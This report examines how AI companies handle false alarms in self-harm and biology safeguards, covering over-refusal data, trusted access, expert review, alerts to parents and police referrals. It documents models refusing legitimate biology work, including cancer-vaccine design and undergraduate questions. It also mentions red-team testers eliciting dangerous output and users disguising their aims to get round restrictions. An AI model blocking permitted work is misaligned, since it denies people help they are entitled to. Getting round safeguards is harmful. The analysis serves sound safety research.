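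OpenAI now alerts some parents about possible self-harm, after human review. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it acknowledged it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and said it preferred that to staying silent. That seems reasonable for a teenager with supportive parents. But if the parents are causing the distress, an alert could make things much worse, even if the teenager was never suicidal.

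Fear of the consequences can also stop people from speaking. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent mentioned consequences outside therapy, above all being put in hospital against their will. The study included only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it doesn't show how many others speak freely. But if users learn that a frank message can bring the police, some will stop sending them, and even a very good classifier will miss those users. Setting the threshold for a severe response too low can therefore cause missed cases as well as false alarms.

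Sending the police is the most dangerous response to a false alarm about self-harm. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the US records signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of the people killed. Most of those encounters did not begin as welfare checks, and the database doesn't measure the risk per visit, which must be small. But the person who answers the door may be frightened, and the officers may have been told to expect a crisis.

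A police visit can also end in hospital. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people in one Pennsylvania county whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Because some doctors committed patients more readily than others, the researchers could estimate the effect on borderline cases, meaning people whom some doctors would have committed and others released. For them, hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The result may not hold elsewhere, and it is weak evidence about people in obvious danger. But borderline cases are the ones a lower threshold would add, and for them a police call might do harm even when the person is unwell.

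OpenAI's decision in August 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police looks sensible on this evidence. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an exception for teenagers, writing that the company would contact the authorities if harm was imminent and it could not reach the parents.

### Facebook's programme

In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for posts that suggested suicidal intent, first in the US and then in most other countries, but not in the European Union, which has stricter privacy rules. Reviewers read what the software flagged and could send the user information about support or, in urgent cases, contact emergency services. According to Mark Zuckerberg, the company helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the year to November 2018.

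Facebook's engineers said in 2018 that their early classifiers had trouble with jokes, such as a student's complaint that homework made them want to die. One remedy was to train the software on posts that friends had reported but reviewers had judged not to be serious, since these were the harmless posts most like dangerous ones. Friends' comments also helped, because people respond differently to jokes than to real threats. An AI company has no such reports or comments for private chats.

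The programme's 3,500 interventions included people who would have been safe anyway, and the count doesn't show how many were harmed. Natasha Singer of The New York Times reported in 2018 that police in South Carolina had found a man during a suicide attempt because Facebook told them where he was. In Ohio, a woman told the officer who came to see her that she was not suicidal, but he said she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there.

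An outsider can't tell whether the Ohio case was a false alarm. Barnett and Torous (2019) argued that Facebook was effectively running a public health programme and should be open about how well it worked. An AI company that starts notifying people could at least publish how many of its alerts turned out to be unnecessary and what happened after them.

### Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

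In biology, a false alarm usually leaves students, patients, clinicians and researchers with a worse answer or none. How much they lose again depends on how the system responds to the alarm. With Claude Fable 5, a student whose ordinary question is sent to a less capable model will probably still get a good answer, but a scientist who needs the stronger model loses more.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Cremieux's opinion post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* complains that the launch safeguards blocked questions about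 personal health and undergraduate coursework.

Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users should now find it much easier to ask about symptoms, lab results and biology they are studying, and clinicians should get more help with clinical tasks.

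If the new classifier still catches everything the old one correctly caught, at least 85% of the fallbacks at launch were false alarms by Anthropic's current standard. As a safety margin, the company also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

Professional biologists have gained much less. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus-class models for now.

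### The price of Astra's caution

GPT-6 Astra blocks more of the dangerous biology content than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but also more of the harmless content. In September 2026 OpenAI published results from SecureBio, which tested each model with its safeguards on, and from its own refusal test, which covers only the chat model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio: refused, of requests it marked for refusal | not given | 66.2% | 82.9% |
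| SecureBio: allowed, of benign requests | not given | 99% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI: safe replies to severe requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| OpenAI: safe replies to dual-use requests | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI: benign requests not wrongly refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The false-alarm rate rose nearly fivefold on SecureBio's test and doubled on OpenAI's, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls its result a slight regression, which is fair for a rise of 1.1 percentage points. But Astra is safer than GPT-5.5 and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

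The trade-off looks worse in live traffic, where the great majority of questions are harmless. Suppose that SecureBio would want 100 of every 10,000 biology requests refused. At the rates in the table, Astra would refuse about 17 more of those than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also about 366 more harmless requests, or roughly 22 for each extra dangerous one. That would be worth it if missing a dangerous request is more than 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is easy to believe when the request could lead to an epidemic but less so when it is borderline.

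The real ratio is probably better than 22 to one because many of SecureBio's benign prompts are close to the boundary, unlike most people's biology questions. The benign set is also small, and Astra wrongly refused only about seven prompts in it.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that over-refusal is a problem for only a minority of general-access models. Even the strictest of the 52 models tested answered 75% of the benign prompts. But SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, so the protection gained from extra false alarms may not last long.

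### Complaints from working biologists

Researchers describe a bigger problem than SecureBio's figures suggest. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said that using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 was a daily experience "of frustration". Boyle helped write the benchmark, so he isn't neutral, but its high refusal rates on routine tasks support his complaint.

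SecureBio's benchmark consists of single questions, many of which a student might ask. Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark tests agents on whole analyses, in which a refusal at any step can ruin the task. If an agent needs 30 steps and a filter wrongly stops 2% of them at random, about 45% of tasks will fail. Wintermute and colleagues also found that refusals varied between runs, so a scientist may not be able to predict whether a job will finish.

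Researchers found that the gap between refusals of routine tasks and refusals of hidden hazards widened as the laboratory safety level rose from one to three. Level three is for work with pathogens that can cause serious disease through the air, so the people most affected may include those developing vaccines against them.

LatchBio reports that other models' safeguards often made them refuse harmless work, such as designing cancer vaccines or reasoning about how a drug acts on the body, but it found no such refusals by Grok 4.6. According to xAI, Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of LatchBio's refusal benchmark. A score just above 50% would still mean getting nearly half the tasks wrong, but the result is further evidence that a system can detect hidden hazards without blocking most routine work.

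None of these tests measures how much refusals set research back. A refusal may delay a scientist by five minutes or lead them to give up on a line of work. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether conservative filters keep meaningful help from attackers or mainly get in the way of legitimate research.

A false alarm does still more harm when a company acts against the account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they meant any harm. They had reportedly got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Those are better grounds for acting than a single alarming question, but if the users had an innocent reason for secrecy, a false alarm cut them off from Claude entirely.

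### Trusted access for biology

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, because a scientist and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic now do something similar.

OpenAI's programme is for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, diagnostics and supervised teaching. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, including a named person to oversee access, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access whenever it thinks this is necessary.

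OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers". Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the company says it still blocks weapons-related content and other acute risks, and still monitors for abuse.

A virologist at a large university could qualify and finally get help with those failing cultures. An independent scientist, a student working alone or a doctor with a personal account could not, at least without an institution to apply for them. A small laboratory may be eligible in principle but have nobody to run the required controls. OpenAI also reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for eligible institutions and may turn applicants away, according to its *Request access*. It does sponsor access for some developers of epidemic defences, as *Strengthening societal resilience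 with Rosalind Biodefense* describes.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. Fable was not among the models listed when Anthropic introduced the programme. In *Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic invited life science researchers to apply through the programme for access to that model's advanced capabilities.

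Trusted access can make a strict public filter easier to justify, because some of the people whom false alarms harm most have another way to get an answer. False alarms still do as much harm as before to everyone who can't qualify for that access.

### Why self-harm has no equivalent

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a trusted access programme for self-harm. One reason is that a credential is much weaker evidence of safety there than in biology. A post at a well-run laboratory gives some assurance that a person's questions about viruses are legitimate, but a licensed nurse who asks about overdoses may still be at risk of self-harm. Olfson and colleagues (2023) found that registered nurses in the US had a higher risk of suicide than people who worked outside health care.

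People wrongly flagged in the two fields also need different things. A blocked virologist needs restricted detail, while the novelist, the widow and the person having a bad week mostly need the system to respond normally. An application form would not help the second group, and few people would want to tell an AI company about their state of mind just to avoid helpline suggestions.

A narrower programme might still make sense. Clinicians who help suicidal patients make their homes safer have to discuss particular methods, and suicide researchers and people who train crisis counsellors have similar needs. A hospital could apply on their behalf and limit access to work accounts, much as a laboratory does for biology. A clinician with access may still be personally at risk, so the service would need to watch for signs of distress and offer help.

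## Expert review: who writes the rules and who judges the flagged cases

"Expert review" can mean any of four jobs: writing the taxonomy, labelling examples for training and tests, trying to break the system before release, and deciding what to do about a live case. So a company can truthfully say that hundreds of doctors have worked on its safeguards even if no doctor ever reads a flagged conversation.

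OpenAI has published the most about who does each job, and more about biology than about self-harm.

| Job | Biology | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the rules | Specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons, virology and computational biology | Psychiatrists and psychologists, some with expertise in suicide prevention or forensic psychology |
| Labelling and rating | People with master's degrees or doctorates in biology | Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors |
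| Trying to break the system | Testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and professional jailbreakers | No comparable campaign described |
| Deciding live cases | Biothreat experts and operations staff | "A small team of specially trained people" |

OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone on that small team is a clinician.

### Work done before a case arises

Some of the rules are clinical judgements that an engineer would struggle to make. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, are notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. OpenAI says clinicians helped decide when ChatGPT should write one, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should take it into account.

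People who have had suicidal thoughts have a different kind of expertise from psychologists who know which replies the guidelines recommend. For example, someone who has been suicidal may remember which reply made them stop talking. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the International Association for Suicide Prevention was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with this experience to advise on Claude's responses. OpenAI describes its own advisers by profession.

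OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300, had helped with labelling and rating over the previous few months. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies in serious mental health situations. If all 170 clinicians had shared that review equally, each would have read about 11 replies, so the size of the network is a poor guide to how much checking took place.

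Testing the biology safeguards takes skill at breaking AI systems and enough knowledge of biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI notes that few people have both, so it uses specialists of each kind and pairs them up for the most sophisticated tests. Other companies hire biologists too. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company paid David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and that he "went cold" when it told him how to plan a massacre.

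### How often experts agree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. The replies were about mental health in general, emotional reliance on AI and suicide. These figures don't measure how often clinicians agree that a user is at risk.

Whether 71% agreement is good depends on what share of replies the clinicians approved of, which OpenAI doesn't report. If each clinician approved of half, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance. If each approved of 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be only slightly better.

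Disagreement also limits how well a model can appear to do. Suppose every reply has a right answer and each clinician finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If two clinicians agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time (q). If they agree 77% of the time, q is about 87%. A perfect model scored against one clinician's labels would therefore appear wrong 13% to 18% of the time. A majority vote of three clinicians would be right about 92% to 95% of the time, so paying for three opinions helps a lot if the disagreements are slips.

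Collecting more expert votes helps much less if the experts disagree on principle. Some clinicians may want every mention of suicidal thoughts to bring up a helpline, while others think this drives people away. More votes would then only show which view is more common on the panel.

Label errors do the most damage when true cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a user at risk, and that an expert mislabels 2% of each group. The expert will mark 98 of the real cases as risky, but also 198 harmless conversations. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 real cases, so it would seem to have found 98 of 296, a recall of 33%. If a second expert with the same error rate rereads just those 296 conversations, about 96 real cases and four harmless ones keep the label, and the classifier's apparent recall rises to 96%. Because this second review takes little work, it makes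 sense to have experts check one another's labels before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

The effect of expert disagreement on training depends on the method. If 60% of experts consider a certain kind of text dangerous, a conventional classifier trained on enough of their individual labels should learn to score it at about 0.6, which reflects the disagreement. A reasoning model rewarded for matching the experts' labels learns to always answer "dangerous", which hides the disagreement. That answer matches the label 60% of the time, while varying its answers in proportion to the experts' views would match only 52% of the time.

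OpenAI's biology experts "cross-calibrated" their labels, presumably by comparing and adjusting them, but OpenAI gives no agreement rate. Cross-calibration should remove careless mistakes and make the experts apply the policy consistently, but it can't settle whether the policy puts the limit in the right place. OpenAI concedes that some high-risk content may get through because experts don't fully agree on dual use.

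OpenAI's tests of the ChatGPT agent give a rough idea of how far trained biologists and the company can differ about what is unsafe. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they thought were safe but worth a look, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk, so at least 94 of the 110 that the testers had called unsafe did not. On manual review, the company decided that some of those 16 were allowed. The testers had been told to aim for a high score, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful cases.

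### A biology case from flag to ban

If an account keeps asking for restricted help with a virus and the automated review passes the case to a person, that person can check the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. This context may distinguish a frustrated virologist from someone collecting instructions for making a weapon.

According to OpenAI, reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks the rules, needs closer investigation or can be dismissed. Specialists in biological threats help review the biology cases. If reviewers find an attempt to create a threat, the company bans the user and tries to stop them from returning with another account. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI gives no target time for these reviews, but a delay of a few days would matter less here than in a suicidal crisis if attacks do take weeks or months to plan.

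OpenAI has tested this process once in public view. During the trials of the ChatGPT agent, it sent two days of the testers' traffic through the normal enforcement system. OpenAI reports that every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk human review and that the operations team banned them all. This shows that the system can carry a case from flagging through review to a ban. But there were at most 16 testers, and a system that missed 17% of such people would still catch all 16 about once in 20 tries. The testers were also sending dangerous requests continually, which a patient attacker would avoid. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless biologists the same process would have banned.

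In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said that biology safeguards need "near perfection" and that human monitoring must quickly find harmful uses that automated detection misses. Reviewers can only partly do this, because software also chooses the accounts they read. They can catch a user whose requests got past the blocking system if a later scan flags the account. If nothing flags it, reviewers will open it only if an outsider reports it.

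### A self-harm case from flag to alert

In self-harm cases, human review can lead to a message to someone who knows the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the process for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If the system detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. Parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026 the company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

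Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, and aim to do so in under an hour. The notification says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcript.

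The warning gives the user a chance to reach out first, which may be better than a message from a company. It could also make some people stop writing. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so during a review would stop the notification.

An hour is fast for a human review, but someone in immediate danger may need help sooner, so the chat model still has to handle the most dangerous part of the conversation alone. The feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how many people have enrolled.

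Human review after the automated stages makes sense for alerts because a false alert can do real harm. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the two automated stages left 1,283 true cases and 499 false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true cases and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, about 1,155 true cases and 50 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 72% to 96%, while overall recall would fall from 85.5% to 77%. That loss wouldn't be worth accepting for a helpline banner, which Anthropic shows without waiting for a reviewer.

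Anthropic's protocol doesn't describe any alerts to relatives or friends. It relies on the user to contact a helpline, whose staff may include counsellors, volunteers and people with relevant personal experience. These staff can ask the user questions, which OpenAI's reviewers apparently can't, but they never hear from users who ignore the banner.

The main outside evidence on OpenAI's alerts is discouraging. In the test mentioned earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, received alerts only on accounts with weeks of history. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts.

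Two alerts from 450 prompts understates how well the system worked, since one teenager in crisis may send dozens of messages and the parents need only one alert. The lack of any alerts from about a dozen new accounts is more informative. If all of those accounts deserved an alert, this result would be unlikely unless the true alert rate for such accounts was below roughly 22%. Reviewers may have seen the conversations and recognised them as tests. A system that waits for weeks of history would avoid many false alarms from jokes and song lyrics, but would miss a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.

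### When the company calls the police

OpenAI decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* contrasts this with a human therapist, who, according to the article, would have to report a patient at risk of suicide. Therapists' legal duties vary from place to place, and a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding whether to report. A reviewer with a transcript has much less information, which is a reason to be slower to involve the police. OpenAI was still working out the details of its exception for teenagers when it introduced parental controls.

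The clearest public example of a referral decision going wrong involves violence. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user in Canada who had described gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the user had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

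In this case the classifier worked and people read the conversations, but OpenAI did not refer the account because its criteria required credible and imminent planning. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

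She also disclosed that the user had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public. A ban in a biology case would likewise protect nobody if the user could open another account.

With hindsight the old criterion looks too strict, but OpenAI hasn't said how many similar accounts it banned whose owners never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a looser rule could send the police to many harmless people. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about their decisions rather than report more users.

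In biology cases, OpenAI seems to have rarely, if ever, notified the police. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, again citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that over about a year, hundreds of users asked how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI reported none of the accounts it suspended, and the law didn't require it to. Most of the users may have been curious or testing the system, but suspension doesn't stop a determined attacker from using another company's model.

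### Reading private conversations

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and review means a stranger may read them. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It doesn't say how many people may open a given conversation or how long it keeps review records.

Users may also not distinguish safety review from other human reading of their chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. The case for this reading is much weaker than the case for checking whether someone is in danger, but news of it may also discourage people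 from mentioning suicide.

The work can also harm reviewers. A former reviewer whom the Pulitzer Center story calls Sarah felt "like she read people's diaries for a living". In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Blurring images or muting videos can make moderation easier, but a reviewer judging suicidal intent has to read the painful sentences. Shorter shifts and counselling may help, but they would require more reviewers.

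OpenAI says its safety review team is small but has published no staffing figures, and Pulitzer Center's reporting suggests that the team is overwhelmed. If 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week had a linked parent or a Trusted Contact, and each case took ten minutes, the reading would take 2,000 hours a week. That would require 50 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms or the extra staff needed to answer within an hour at night. If 10% of those users were enrolled, the company would need 500. A small team can keep up only if few people enrol or the software passes on very few cases, and either way most people at risk get no human review.

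Biology should produce far fewer serious cases, but each may take much longer and require a specialist who is hard to replace.

### Who checks the reviewers

The experts advise the company, which makes the decisions. It also chooses whom to consult, what to ask them and what to publish afterwards. When a new model has dangerous biological capabilities, a group of OpenAI's own leaders assesses the safeguards and advises management on whether to release it. A committee of the company's board oversees this process.

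The company also decides what its staff look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Even skilled investigators could therefore have missed suicidal users.

The problem with paid expert review is that outsiders can't check the result. Payment doesn't make an expert's judgement worthless, and a company could hardly expect virologists to label thousands of replies for free. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece by a former OpenAI safety lead, calls for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. It criticises OpenAI for publishing the share of users with suicidal thoughts without earlier figures for comparison.

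Such reports would be more useful if they covered the reviewers too. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many flags its reviewers dismiss, how often two reviewers disagree, how many banned users win their appeals or how often it meets its one-hour target. OpenAI already has most of this information. Finding out whether an alert helped would take more work. For example, OpenAI could send parents and Trusted Contacts a short survey some weeks later, but their answers might be wrong, since a teenager may hide the truth from a worried parent.

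Outside testers could supply some of the missing evidence, but they also need funding. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it rates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. It gave ChatGPT its worst rating for teenagers, so industry funding evidently did not lead to a favourable review in that case.
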